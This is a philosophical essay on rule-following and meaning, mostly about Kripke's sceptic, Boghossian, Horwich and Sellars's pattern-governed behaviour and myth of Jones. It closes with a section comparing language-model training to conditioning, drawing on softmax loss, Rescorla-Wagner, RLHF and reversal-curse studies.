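Boghossian's argument is strong against theories that explain meaning one word at a time. A functional-role theorist could try to avoid the circle by defining all of a person's beliefs together, through their places in a single structure of causes and effects. The theorist would then not have to specify the content of one belief before the others. But the structure would include the steps that lead Neil from a cow to "horse", so the theorist would still have to separate the mistaken steps from the correct ones.

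### An ideal law of use

Paul Horwich, who defends a use theory of meaning, looks for a law instead of a set of ideal conditions. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) quotes his definition, on which a word gets its meaning from whatever non-semantic feature explains its overall use. That feature is an idealised law, according to which the relevant experts regularly accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. For "red", the law is roughly that people accept "That is red" when they have the kind of visual experience that red surfaces normally cause.

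Actual speech departs from the law, as real gases depart from the ideal gas laws. Horwich can therefore treat Neil's remark about the cow as the result of interference. He can also answer the sceptic about quus. The woman learned to add small numbers column by column, carrying as she went, and the same procedure explains why she says 125. A law with a sudden break at 57 would make her use of "+" harder to explain.

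Horwich denies that the law is itself a norm. A medicine has a dose that patients ought not to exceed, but its chemical composition is not normative. Similarly, a word's meaning could have consequences for what people ought to say without itself being a norm. This is a good reply to the claim that no natural fact could have such consequences.

It is less clear that the theory can deal with regular mistakes. If someone never carries when adding, the law that best explains their answers is a law of adding without carrying. Horwich's definition refers to experts, so he can say that this person uses "+" with the meaning it has for people who add well. But an expert at addition is someone who usually gets sums right, and the theory cannot identify experts this way without assuming what "+" means. It needs another test, such as whose answers people defer to, but people sometimes defer to someone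 who is wrong.

The definition also relies on the idea of accepting a sentence, which sounds like holding it true. Janović and Babič explain that Horwich tries to describe acceptance in physical, behavioural and psychological terms by inferring what people accept from what they say and do. The inference uses principles of reasoning and decision, so the theory assumes that speakers are at least roughly rational.

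### Agreement with other speakers

Another response is to look for the standard outside the individual. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact makes it true that Jones means addition, but holds that Smith is justified in saying that he does if Jones's answers generally agree with Smith's own. This explains how people talk about meaning and why they correct one another.

Boghossian objects that the reference to other people is unnecessary. If Smith knew that he was drunk and making mistakes, he would not demand that Jones agree with him. He would demand agreement only with the answers he gives when he adds reliably. But then the test is whether Jones usually gives the sum, and one can state that condition without mentioning Smith.

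Crispin Wright once defended a bolder view: a speaker's use is correct if it agrees with the community's, and the community has no further standard to meet. This allows for individual mistakes. But Boghossian remarks that a cow that fools Neil in the dark could also fool 17,000 people like him, and "horse" would then mean "horse or cow" for the whole community. A supporter of Wright's view might reply that only the community's judgements in daylight count. This again appeals to ideal conditions, and Neil could make the same appeal without the community, since he too would correct himself in the morning.

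Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, gives the community a different role. He argues that speakers continually adjust their behaviour to one another's, which allows a language to change while its rules remain shared. But he also holds that an observer outside a practice cannot tell whether its members are following rules or only behaving regularly, and that one has to consider the practice from the point of view of a "we" to do so. A behaviourist who wants to explain rules from the observer's position therefore cannot use Huemer's account.

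### How rule-following might have begun

Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, asks how creatures without rules could have come to follow them. He focuses on basic rules, such as the one for "crimson", which most people follow without being able to define the word. In his sense, people follow such a rule when they try to track a property while knowing that they may fail. They usually do this by habit, but they remain in control if they notice when something goes wrong. For example, someone may take a pepper for a tomato out of habit, but will look again after the first bite.

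Pettit imagines creatures like human beings who do not yet have this ability, and describes three developments:

- Through something like conditioning, they become sensitive to the members of a class, as simple animals can.
- They act together for shared goals, and this makes them aware of the class as something they have in common.
- They teach and learn from one another, so when two of them classify a thing differently, they conclude that at least one of them is not working properly.

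For example, suppose two of these creatures are gathering red berries together, and one puts an orange berry in the basket and the other takes it out. Each now has a reason to look at the berry again, so they differ in more than their habits.

Pettit's story explains how disagreement could come to count as a sign of error, and it gives conditioning a real part in this. Pettit takes joint action and teaching for granted because psychologists have documented both. Alexander Miller has suggested that an earlier version of the story was circular, because it presupposed the rule-following it was meant to explain. The worry is serious because creatures that pursue a shared goal seem to need thoughts about the goal, and a thought can already be correct or incorrect. If so, Pettit may explain how creatures that have some thoughts come to follow rules, but not how anything comes to have content in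 the first place.

### The same problem for functional roles

Kripke's argument applies to functional-role semantics as well as behaviourism if conceptual-role theories are dispositional theories, as Boghossian holds. A naturalist describes the role of "+" as a pattern of causes and effects, in which thinking "68 + 57" tends to lead to thinking "125". That tendency is a disposition, even though it concerns inner states and not speech. Some people also tend to go from "68 + 57" to "115", and the naturalist has to explain why that tendency isn't part of what they mean by "+".

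Block wrote that theorists of conceptual role must choose between an ideal role and what people actually do, and admitted that he was not sure what to say. Boghossian answers that actual dispositions cannot be the right choice, because they include dispositions to make mistakes.

Naturalists have one advantage over behaviourists because they can look at the mechanism. If nothing in a speaker's head checks whether a number is below 57, that is evidence against quus. But the mechanism may be faulty. A calculator that fails to carry can be described as a faulty adding machine or as a working machine for adding without carrying. Its wiring is the same under both descriptions, and people choose the first because they know what its makers intended. The makers' intentions also have content, which a theory of content would have to explain. Circuits that add numbers inside a neural network raise the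 same problem.

Kripke's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a naturalist functional-role theory to behaviourism. Its sceptical conclusion is also hard to accept, because if every statement about what a sentence means were false, no sentence would mean anything, and a meaningless sentence cannot be false. Boghossian concludes that the argument must contain a mistake, and suggests that the mistake is to assume that content has to consist of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists this view, non-reductionism, and dispositionalism as the two most widely discussed replies. Non-reductionism avoids the objections to dispositionalism, but Boghossian acknowledges that it makes it hard to see how the content of a thought can cause anything.

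Normativists about functional role claim to escape the argument in a similar way. For them, the role of "+" includes the fact that a speaker may go from "68 + 57" to "125" and may not go to "5", so they do not have to derive this from anyone's habits. They must then explain where such permissions come from. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* explains that Brandom wants to start the theory of meaning from the concept of a social norm, and calls the chapter defending this approach one of the least satisfactory in his book.

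*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* describes Brandom's view that a practice contains a norm if people punish departures from a regularity. This explains how a norm can exist before anyone states it. But punishments are also behaviour, and a finite record of them fits many patterns. A community can also punish a speaker who is right, as when a family scolds a child for saying that whales are not fish. To exclude such cases, Brandom needs people to apply sanctions correctly, which assumes the correctness that sanctions were supposed to explain.

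## Sellars on behaviour shaped by a pattern

Sellars began *Some Reflections on Language Games* with a problem much like the possible circularity in Brandom's account of sanctions. If people learn to speak by learning to obey rules, they seem to need a language before they can learn one. Sellars avoided the problem by giving conditioning a large role in language learning.

### The regress of rules

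Suppose that a child learns English by learning to obey rules such as "Call ripe satsumas 'orange'". Sellars argued against this idea in steps:

1. Learning a language is learning to obey its rules.
2. A rule for using a word is a sentence about that word, so it belongs to a language for talking about the first language. Logicians call this a metalanguage.
3. To obey the rule, the learner has to understand the sentence, and so must already have learned the metalanguage.
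4. By step 1, learning the metalanguage means learning to obey its rules, which belong to a third language that the learner must have learned earlier still.
5. The same is true of the third language and of every language after it, so nobody could ever learn a first language.

According to Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, Sellars did not think a child could escape the regress by grasping the rule in thought, without words, because he regarded thinking as an activity with its own rules. A child who had to be aware of a rule before learning to speak would first have to learn to be aware of rules, and the regress would start again in thought. Tripodi remarks that this reply is dated, since many people have come to believe, after Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), that the rules of thought are innate and so don't have to be learned.

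Innate rules would stop the regress, but a child follows them without consulting them. The child's brain works in a way that fits the rules, presumably because of evolution. So someone who believes in innate rules must still explain, as Sellars tried to, how behaviour can depend on a rule that the agent has never considered.

An endless series of rules is vicious only if a thought of the rule has to cause each correct act. Sellars did not object to such a series in itself. In an earlier discussion he pointed out that the higher rules largely repeat the lower ones, as a rule for naming the name of a name repeats a rule for naming a name.

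Sellars thought that speakers make moves in a language only if they do so because of the system to which the moves belong. This rules out the simpler account on which speakers merely conform to rules. A cat that walks across a chessboard may push a pawn one square forward, which the rules allow, but it hasn't made a move in chess, because the rules had nothing to do with where it put its paw.

Sellars held that behaviour can occur because of a pattern that the agent knows nothing about. He offered this as an alternative to the two apparent possibilities, that speakers intend to follow the system, which leads back to the regress, or that they fit it by accident, like the cat.

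### The dance of the bees

His example was the dance by which a honeybee, back from a field of clover, directs other bees to the food. The bee turns and wiggles in a complicated sequence. It seems right to say that it makes each wiggle because of the dance, although no bee has the dance in mind. Sellars explained this "because" by evolution:

- Some bees first danced in this way, but not because of the pattern as a whole.
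- The nervous "wiring" that produced the dance helped groups of bees to survive.
- Through heredity and natural selection, all the bees came to have this wiring.

Bees today wiggle as they do because earlier bees danced this way and their groups did well as a result. The cause in this explanation is the behaviour of actual bees, not an abstract pattern. Sellars called behaviour of this kind *pattern-governed*.

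On this account, whether behaviour is pattern-governed depends partly on its history. The first bee to dance may have made the same wiggles as its descendants, but there were no earlier dances to explain why it made them. The first bee and a descendant could therefore be disposed to act identically in every situation, although only the descendant's behaviour is pattern-governed. Quine's stimulus meaning also leaves out this kind of history, because it describes a speaker's dispositions at one date.

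### Learning to complete a pattern

Sellars thought that learning resembles evolution. He suggested treating one animal as a series of short-lived animals, each inheriting its dispositions from the one before. New tendencies then correspond to mutations. The law of effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat responses that have had satisfying results, corresponds to natural selection.

Sellars expected a theory of stimulus, response and reinforcement to explain how a pattern comes to shape behaviour. He thought a learner comes to respond to a pattern as a whole partly by being rewarded for completing "gappy instances" of it. For example, a parent might say "This is orange, so this is …" and smile when the child adds "coloured". Later the parent might leave the gap somewhere else. The child has to fit the missing word to everything around it, which differs from learning a chain in which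 each word triggers the next. In this way the child could learn a simple inference, which Sellars described as responding to one pattern by producing another suitably related to it.

Sellars's later definition, in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, says that pattern-governed behaviour shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to fit it, while tendencies that don't fit have died out. No one has to intend the result. He also warned against taking "pattern" too narrowly. It includes what Wittgenstein called knowing how to go on, such as continuing a series of numbers past the examples, and the recursive patterns that linguists study, in which sentences contain other sentences.

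Sellars was right to include these abilities, but he did not show that reinforcement could produce them. The nested pairs of "if … then" and "either … or" are hard to learn from rewards for filling gaps in familiar sentences, because a new sentence can be nested more deeply than any the child has practised. Research on children also counts against this account of learning. Tripodi cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who pointed out that association and imitation are not enough for learning even simple words. Bloom noted that fourteen-month-olds need a complex set of conceptual and social abilities to do so, including some understanding of other people's minds. Pattern-governed behaviour avoids the regress, but conditioning may be only a small part of how children acquire it.

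Rule-obeying behaviour, unlike pattern-governed behaviour, comes partly from the agent's grasp of a stated rule. Someone learning German might remember that the verb goes at the end of a subordinate clause and put it there for that reason. Sellars said that such a person plays both a game and a "metagame", in which players state the rules of the first game. The learner must already understand the language in which the rule is stated, and Sellars held that this understanding depends on pattern-governed behaviour.

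Twelve years later, Skinner published a similar distinction between contingency-shaped and rule-governed behaviour. But he treated a rule as one more stimulus, whereas Sellars thought a rule also makes behaviour correct or incorrect, even if the person has never heard the rule.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

A clock ought to strike on the hour. The clock cannot obey this rule, but its owner can make sure it strikes on time. Sellars called a rule about how things should be an *ought-to-be*, or "rule of criticism", and a rule about how someone should act an *ought-to-do*, or "rule of action" (O'Shea 2018, *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*). One ought-to-be for English is that, other things being equal, speakers respond to red apples by thinking or saying that this is a red apple.

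Parents who teach a child to speak can reason from an ought-to-be to an ought-to-do. The child ought to say "red" of red things, so the parents ought to do whatever is likely to produce that result. Sellars summed this up by saying that trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey ought-to-do's. The rule about "red" therefore helps to explain why the child says the word, even though the child doesn't yet know the rule.

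Sellars thought that much of human thought, like the striking of a clock, can be correct or incorrect without being an action. People can decide to look into the next room, but they can't decide to take there to be a burglar in it. Responding to an apple with "This is red" is not an action either, though the response can be correct. Sellars compared it to sorrow for a bereaved friend, which is the right thing to feel although nobody can feel it at will. Perceiving and inferring remain pattern-governed even in adults. Smith therefore did not make Jones's inference, because he worked out what he was entitled to say and then said it.

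The distinction also allows for mistakes in teaching. A family that rewards a child for calling whales fish does not change how English speakers ought to use "fish". O'Shea attributes to Sellars the principle that people who accept a norm show it in regular behaviour. These regularities are evidence that a community has the norm, and they explain how the norm affects what people say, but they are not the norm itself.

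Sellars described how children move beyond being trained by learning to talk about words, criticise what other people say and eventually correct their own speech. He denied that they learn to talk about the world first and about language afterwards. In his view, they work tentatively towards all these abilities at once and come to master them together.

As O'Shea explains, Sellars thought that a person knows that an apple is red only if they can give a reason for saying so and have at least an implicit grasp of their own reliability in such cases. A small child may therefore say "This is red" correctly without knowing that the apple is red.

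### Thinking out loud

Sellars recalled in 1975 that he began to take behaviourism seriously as a young professor at the University of Iowa. He was tempted by the idea that learning theory could connect the behaviour of white rats with that of humans. But he could not see how to relate it to intentionality, the fact that thoughts are about things.

Sellars answered by starting from speech that already has meaning. On the view he called *verbal behaviourism*, thinking that it is raining is saying "It is raining" candidly, or having a short-term readiness to say it. Children learn to keep their thoughts private, which he compared to installing a switch. When the switch is off, the child is still ready to speak but says nothing.

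"Saying" here means speaking spontaneously, without trying to tell anyone anything. In *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching* (2025), Gauker, who studied with Sellars, describes an example from Sellars's classes. Sellars asked the students to imagine him arriving at a mailbox, striking his forehead and exclaiming to himself, "I forgot to bring the letters!"

Sellars chose spontaneous remarks because such a remark can itself be the thought, with no earlier thought to explain. If every remark were an action that the speaker performed for a purpose, it would need a thought behind it, and that thought would have to get its content from somewhere other than speech. Language would then be only a tool for expressing thoughts that already had content.

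Sellars admitted that verbal behaviourism was a "radically oversimplified" account of thinking. He proposed it as a rough framework that a more detailed psychology could build on, much as physicists have used familiar objects as models for particles too small to see. It differs from Hempel's and Ryle's behaviourism because it explains thinking in terms of meaningful speech, and describing a noise as meaningful speech already classifies it by its functional role. It therefore does not reduce meaning to movement and sound.

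### The myth of Jones

Sellars went beyond verbal behaviourism in an imaginary history in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He imagined ancestors who speak, reason and act much as we do, but have no concept of an inner thought. He named them Ryleans, after Ryle, because they explain one another entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. They can say what words mean and invent theories about things they cannot observe.

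A Rylean genius called Jones wonders why people often act intelligently while silent. He suggests that unobservable inner episodes, which he calls thoughts, cause what they do. Jones models these episodes on speech, so a thought can mean something or be true, as a remark can. At first his companions use the theory only to explain behaviour. Tom watches Dick pick up an umbrella and concludes, "Dick is thinking that it will rain". Dick can reach the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence.

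Jones then trains Dick to speak about his own thoughts without looking at his own behaviour. When Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour supports the remark and frowns if it does not. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without such evidence. The theory of thoughts has become a way of reporting them, and people begin to say that they each have special access to their own minds.

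Tripodi separates several forms of behaviourism that bear on this story. Sellars agreed with Jones that psychologists should test their claims about thoughts by observing behaviour. But he denied that ordinary mental words can be defined in terms of behaviour, or that scientific psychologists should use only concepts that can be. The thoughts Jones posits are theoretical entities, like molecules, so behaviour can be evidence for them without defining what they are.

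Ryle explained intelligent behaviour by dispositions that people acquire through training, which, unlike drill, develops the pupil's own judgement. According to Tripodi, Sellars also thought this explanation circular, because judgement is a form of thinking and the dispositions were meant to explain thinking.

Dick's training looks thoroughly Skinnerian, with applause as the reward. Sellars later wrote that Dick learns to respond to his thought that it will rain with a second thought, that he is thinking it will rain. Sellars renamed this link an "associative connection" because many American psychologists used "conditioned response" only for links between observable events.

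Tripodi argues that this training would not make Dick like us, because we can report thoughts that we have never had before. If Jones conditions Dick to report the thought that the sun is rising, Dick does not gain the ability to report the thought that the carpet is green. The objection would be decisive if Jones had to train Dick one thought at a time, but Sellars said that pattern-governed behaviour includes knowing how to go on. Dick might learn the general pattern of passing from any thought to a report of it. Sellars would then need to explain how Dick generalises, as Chomsky demanded of Skinner.

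Tripodi also objects that Dick's reasons differ from ours. My reason for believing that I am thinking about the carpet is that I am thinking about it, whereas Dick's justification goes back to Jones's theory, which rests on observed behaviour. This objection is less convincing. If someone asks me why I believe an apple is red, I say that I see it, and I talk about my eyesight only if they doubt that I am reliable. Dick could likewise say that he has the thought, and mention the theory only to defend the reliability of his reports.

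### How much behaviourism remains

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who corresponded with Sellars about intentionality, took him to be a logical behaviourist about meaning. On this reading, "'Rot' means red" is a short way of describing what German speakers do and are disposed to do. Other readers thought the connection between meaning and behaviour was too loose for talk about behaviour to be an adequate basis for understanding talk about meaning.

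Chisholm's reading has some support, because Sellars said that a list of rules could describe a language completely without any statement of meaning. But the list would include what speakers ought to say, and a behaviourist description covers only what they do say. Chisholm is right only if descriptions of behaviour can replace statements about what speakers ought to say, and Sellars denied that they could.

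Functional roles, as Sellars understood them, exist in patterns of behaviour, so speakers could not use words with those roles if there were no such patterns. Some philosophers conclude that his semantics is right only if behaviourism is. They are partly right, because his definition of pattern-governed behaviour refers to reinforcement. If children learn grammar mainly through innate abilities, the definition does not cover much of what they say and would have to allow for other causes. But Sellars's account of meaning could survive that change, because a translator can say that "rot" does the job of "red" without knowing how German children learned either the job or the word.

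Tripodi defends the myth of Jones in a similar way. The story requires only that the Ryleans can speak, so Sellars could give them an innate grammar and an unconscious grasp of other minds without changing its outcome. The details of Dick's training matter more, because Dick learns to report his thoughts through it. According to Tripodi, Ausonio Marras considered the myth logically incoherent, while Timm Triplett and Willem deVries found it implausible as an account of how human abilities developed.

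Gauker raises a problem that no theory of learning would solve. He asks which rules separate the meaning of "dog" from that of "cat". Speakers may infer "animal" from either word, so that inference does not distinguish them. A rule for calling dogs "dogs" in good light would help, but it would need exceptions for a dog that looks like a sheep and a speaker who only glimpses the dog. Adding "other things being equal", as Sellars did for his ought-to-be rules, would not specify which other things have to be equal. Without more examples, it is hard to tell whether the rules are detailed enough to distinguish every word from every other.

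Gauker also imagines a language in which speakers correctly identify dogs, horses and pigs, but the rules let them infer only "How very nice!" from each identification. They would obey the rules perfectly, but their words for animals would be useless. He concludes that Sellars needs to explain how the rules help people to cooperate.

The bee dance suggests part of an answer. Bees dance because dancing has helped them survive, and a human community might similarly keep the inferences that help its members find food or avoid danger. People would then have little reason to teach the useless rules for animals. Sellars resisted the pragmatist idea that we should explain a sentence's meaning by its role in solving problems. But he could still accept this answer if he used a language's success to explain only why people keep its rules, not what its sentences mean. Gauker would still object that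 Sellars's examples, like the remark at the mailbox, concern people talking to themselves, so they don't show how two people use language to do something together.

### Whether the trainers restart the regress

Parents can obey rules about how to teach a child only if they understand those rules. To understand them, they need a language in which to think about the child's words, so Sellars may seem to have merely moved the regress from the child to the parents.

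This is not a problem for any particular child, who can begin without understanding any rules because only the parents need to understand them at that stage. The parents began the same way and learned to understand the rules when they were young. Each generation depends on an earlier one, but no learner has to master an infinite series of languages first.

But this series of generations must have had a beginning, and the first speakers had no trainers who understood rules. Sellars could again appeal to the bees, whose dance developed without a teacher. Early humans might have responded to one another's calls in ways that strengthened some patterns, and only later begun to state and teach rules. His view that children learn to speak and to talk about speech at the same time makes a gradual beginning easier to imagine. But natural selection favours what helps animals survive, which does not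 yet explain how a call could be correct as well as useful. Pettit tries to explain this with his story of creatures with shared goals, but his explanation may be circular too.

Kripke's sceptic raises a different difficulty. If parents teach a child to add using only small numbers, every answer they reward fits quus as well as plus. Sellars can say that the child ought to answer 125 to 68 + 57 because the parents were teaching addition. But the sceptic can ask what makes it true that the parents meant addition, and the same question arises about the grandparents who taught them. Training explains how a standard passes from one generation to another, but not what makes it the standard for addition.

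Klemick, in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, reads Sellars as treating moral "ought" statements as expressions of collective intentions, which come from a shared commitment to the general welfare. If the rules of language work similarly, "Children ought to call red things 'red'" expresses what we speakers intend our children to do and doesn't report an additional fact. A behaviourist then couldn't complain that no one has observed such a fact.

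But an intention to teach addition also has content. According to Sellars, that content depends on a functional role, which in turn depends on rules about what ought to be. The account is therefore circular, since it uses intentions to explain rules and rules to explain intentions. This would defeat an attempt to reduce meaning to conditioning, but Sellars was not attempting that. He could accept that people always explain their norms from within a practice that already has some. He also regarded his theory as scientific naturalism, and O'Shea questions whether a theory that depends on norms in this way is naturalistic.

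## Whether training a language model is conditioning

Sellars relied on conditioning to explain how children learn to speak, but research on children suggests he relied on it too much. A language model looks like a better case for a behaviourist, because it starts with random weights and no built-in grammar and learns through an enormous number of small corrections that all follow the same rule.

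### One training step

Suppose that a training text contains "The tomatoes are ripe, so they are red", and that the network has received everything up to the second "are". Its last layer gives a score to every word in its vocabulary. (Real vocabularies also contain parts of words.) A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(w) is the score of the word w, and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. The *loss*, which training is designed to reduce, is −log p, where p is the probability of the word that actually came next and log is the natural logarithm.

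If the network gives "red" a probability of 0.10, the loss is −log 0.10 = 2.30. If changes to the weights raise the probability to 0.40, the loss falls to −log 0.40 = 0.92. A single training step usually makes a much smaller change, and it combines the corrections from many positions in many texts.

The training program finds the direction of the change by working out how the loss depends on each score. The loss falls fastest when each score moves in proportion to its error, y − p, where y is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word, and p is the probability the model gave that score's word. For "red" the error is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If "green" had a probability of 0.30, its error would be −0.30, and the errors for the rest of the vocabulary would add up to −0.60.

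In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for conditioning in animals with an error term of the same form. Each cue, such as a light or a noise, has an associative strength V. When the cue occurs, its strength changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

In this rule, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, or 0 if the outcome does not occur. ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning. With λ = 1 and αβ = 0.2, successive pairings of a light with food raise the light's strength from 0 to 0.20, then 0.36, then 0.49. The steps shrink because the light predicts the food better each time.

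The rule explains an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin had found in rats a few years earlier. The rats first learned that a shock followed a noise. Kamin then presented a light together with the noise, and the rats learned little about the light. The noise already predicted the shock, so λ − ΣV was close to 0. Similarly, if a language model already gives the next word a probability of 0.99 because of one clue in the text, the error is only 0.01, so the training step does little to strengthen the other clues.

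In the last layer of a network, training changes the weight between a unit and a word by η(y − p)h, where η is the learning rate, y is 1 if the word comes next and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability of the word, and h is the unit's activation. This is close to Rescorla and Wagner's rule, with activations in place of cues and a probability in place of the sum of the cues' associative strengths.

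Training a language model on text resembles Pavlov's kind of conditioning, in which one event signals another whatever the animal does, because the text continues in the same way whatever the network predicts. In Skinner's kind, the consequence depends on the animal's response.

The network can make a large error in this sense without breaking a rule of language. The value of y is 1 for whatever word came next, so a text that calls whales fish trains the network to continue "The whale is a" with "fish". The error is also calculated the same way whether the word follows from a rule or a mere association, so the network has to learn the difference from the texts themselves, for example from people correcting one another.

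### What hidden layers add

Rescorla and Wagner's rule starts from a list of cues, and there are simple combinations of cues that it cannot learn. Suppose that the cues are "ripe", "unripe" and "not", and that the network has to predict the colour of a tomato:

- "ripe" → "red"
- "not ripe" → "green"
- "unripe" → "green"
- "not unripe" → "red"

Putting "not" before "ripe" has to make "red" less likely, but putting it before "unripe" has to make "red" more likely. No single strength for "not" can do both. A psychologist can keep the rule by adding "not ripe" to the list as a separate cue, but the rule does not explain where that cue came from.

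A network with hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, can form the cue through training. The program passes the error back from the last layer to the earlier ones. Suppose that a hidden unit is joined to "red" by a weight of 2 and to "green" by a weight of −1. Leaving other words aside, its share of the error in the earlier example is

0.90 × 2 + (−0.30) × (−1) = 2.1.

The share is positive, so the loss would fall if this unit were more active in this context. The program therefore changes the weights that lead into the unit and repeats the calculation for the layer before it. Over many examples, a unit or a group of units can come to respond to "not" and "ripe" together, although nobody listed that combination.

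Neural networks give behaviourists part of an answer to Chomsky, who complained that nobody had explained what makes a new sentence similar to familiar ones. Two sentences are similar for a network if they produce similar activations, and training determines which sentences do. But this answer depends on internal states, which Skinner hoped to leave out. Rescorla and Wagner's rule for conditioning also has no counterpart to backpropagation, which passes the error back through the network's layers, and neuroscientists disagree about whether brains do anything like it.

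### Reinforcement after pretraining

Developers call this first stage *pretraining* and usually train the model further afterwards. Janović and Babič mention training on inputs paired with approved outputs, and reinforcement learning with human feedback. Reinforcement learning is much closer to Skinner's experiments, because the model first writes an answer and then receives a score that depends on it. The score may come from a second network that imitates people's judgements of which answers are better or, for mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result.

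Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem and only one is right. The right answer scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method changes the probability of each answer in proportion to its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. It makes every step in the right answer more probable, including any bad step that happened to do no harm. Skinner described a similar effect in pigeons, which repeated whatever they had been doing when food happened to arrive.

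People who judge answers for such training often work from written guidelines, so they resemble the parents in Sellars's account, who obey rules about teaching that the child does not yet know. But by this stage the model has already been pretrained on far more text than any child could hear. Janović and Babič point out that adults introduce a child to a small, selected set of words, some of them linked to visible things, whereas a model receives an enormous, largely unselected body of text.

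The claim that training resembles conditioning is therefore reasonable, except that training also passes error back through hidden layers. A stronger claim is that the trained model is only a bundle of conditioned responses, meaning separate links from contexts to words, each with a strength that depends on its own history.

Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, explains why the stronger claim doesn't follow. He uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. "It predicts the next word" states the problem but leaves the procedure open, because many procedures could make the same predictions. Kelly compares this to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the shape of its drainage system.

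One of Kelly's examples is the *induction head*, a part of the attention mechanism that copies sequences. If an invented name such as "Vorlan Teck" has appeared once in a text, an induction head can raise the probability of "Teck" when "Vorlan" appears again, even if the name was never in the training text. A collection of links between particular words could not copy a new name like this. Kelly reports that induction heads form quite suddenly early in training, at the same time as models abruptly become better at learning from the text in their input.

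Kelly accepts that the training objective explains a good deal, including the tendency of models to give a probable answer rather than an accurate one. His argument leaves open what procedure the model uses, which might involve something like inference or might be a large set of copying tricks. He is right that the objective cannot settle this, and the same reasoning applies to people. Even if reinforcement taught a child to speak, it would not follow that the child has learned only separate responses.

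### Trained on "A is B", asked for "B is A"

If a model were only a set of trained links, it should have the links that training strengthened and lack the others. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested a simple case in *The Reversal Curse*, using invented celebrities and achievements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Neither the person nor the film existed, so earlier training could not have supplied the answers.

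They used 30 facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, and wrote 30 versions of each. The training set also contained other facts in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be turned round. After training, the researchers asked questions in both directions. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, gave these results:

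| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names, which partly explains the 50 per cent. The failure in reverse was more complete than the scores suggest, because a model that had learned "Daphne Barrington is the director" gave her name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set when it received the description. Larger data sets and other models did not change the result.

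Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with questions about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but did not name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training texts contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

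The usual explanation of the reversal curse is that training on "A is B" directly strengthens only the prediction of B from A (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). Ordinary conditioning can also produce one-way links, as in the monkeys and baboons that failed Sidman's tests of symmetry. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, an early attempt at a remedy, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing direction by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

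Another explanation, suggested in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), is that a model represents a person differently as the subject of a sentence and as the answer it is about to produce. These representations arise in different layers, and the model fails to connect them. A human reader, by contrast, easily recognises Paris as the same city in a book about the Olympics and in a book about the French Revolution.

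*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) shows that the failure depends on the training method and that the remedies are limited. It compares ordinary next-word training with methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the network to restore them. Networks given ordinary training still scored close to 0 per cent on reversed questions. Those trained with the other methods did better, but only when the experimenters had sometimes hidden the name that the reversed question asked for.

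| Test material | Restoring hidden words from both sides | Next-word training with hidden words added | Either method, without hiding the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a classifier found no distinctive relation between them. The network seemed to have stored two facts where a person would have one. The classifier could detect only linear relations, though, so it may have missed a more complicated one.

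Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, obtained reversed answers from next-word training without including the reversed questions. They trained a model with one billion weights on 100 imaginary couples, using questions of this kind:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" → "Bob"
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" → "Alice"
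- "The name of Bob is?" → "Bob"

They then asked the model who Bob's wife was. Nearly half the answers were correct, compared with almost none after training on the husbands alone. None of the training questions went from "Bob" to "Alice", so the model must have combined other links. This counts against the claim that a model has only the links that training directly strengthened. But the model was right only about 10 per cent of the time when the names were three pieces long, and it sometimes answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

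Masked diffusion models, which restore hidden text throughout a passage, fail at reversal less often, but *DiffER* (2026) finds that they still fail, partly because hiding "New" while leaving "York" visible lets the network restore the name from its other half. In October, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still listed reversal failures among the problems that access to the text on both sides of a word had not removed.

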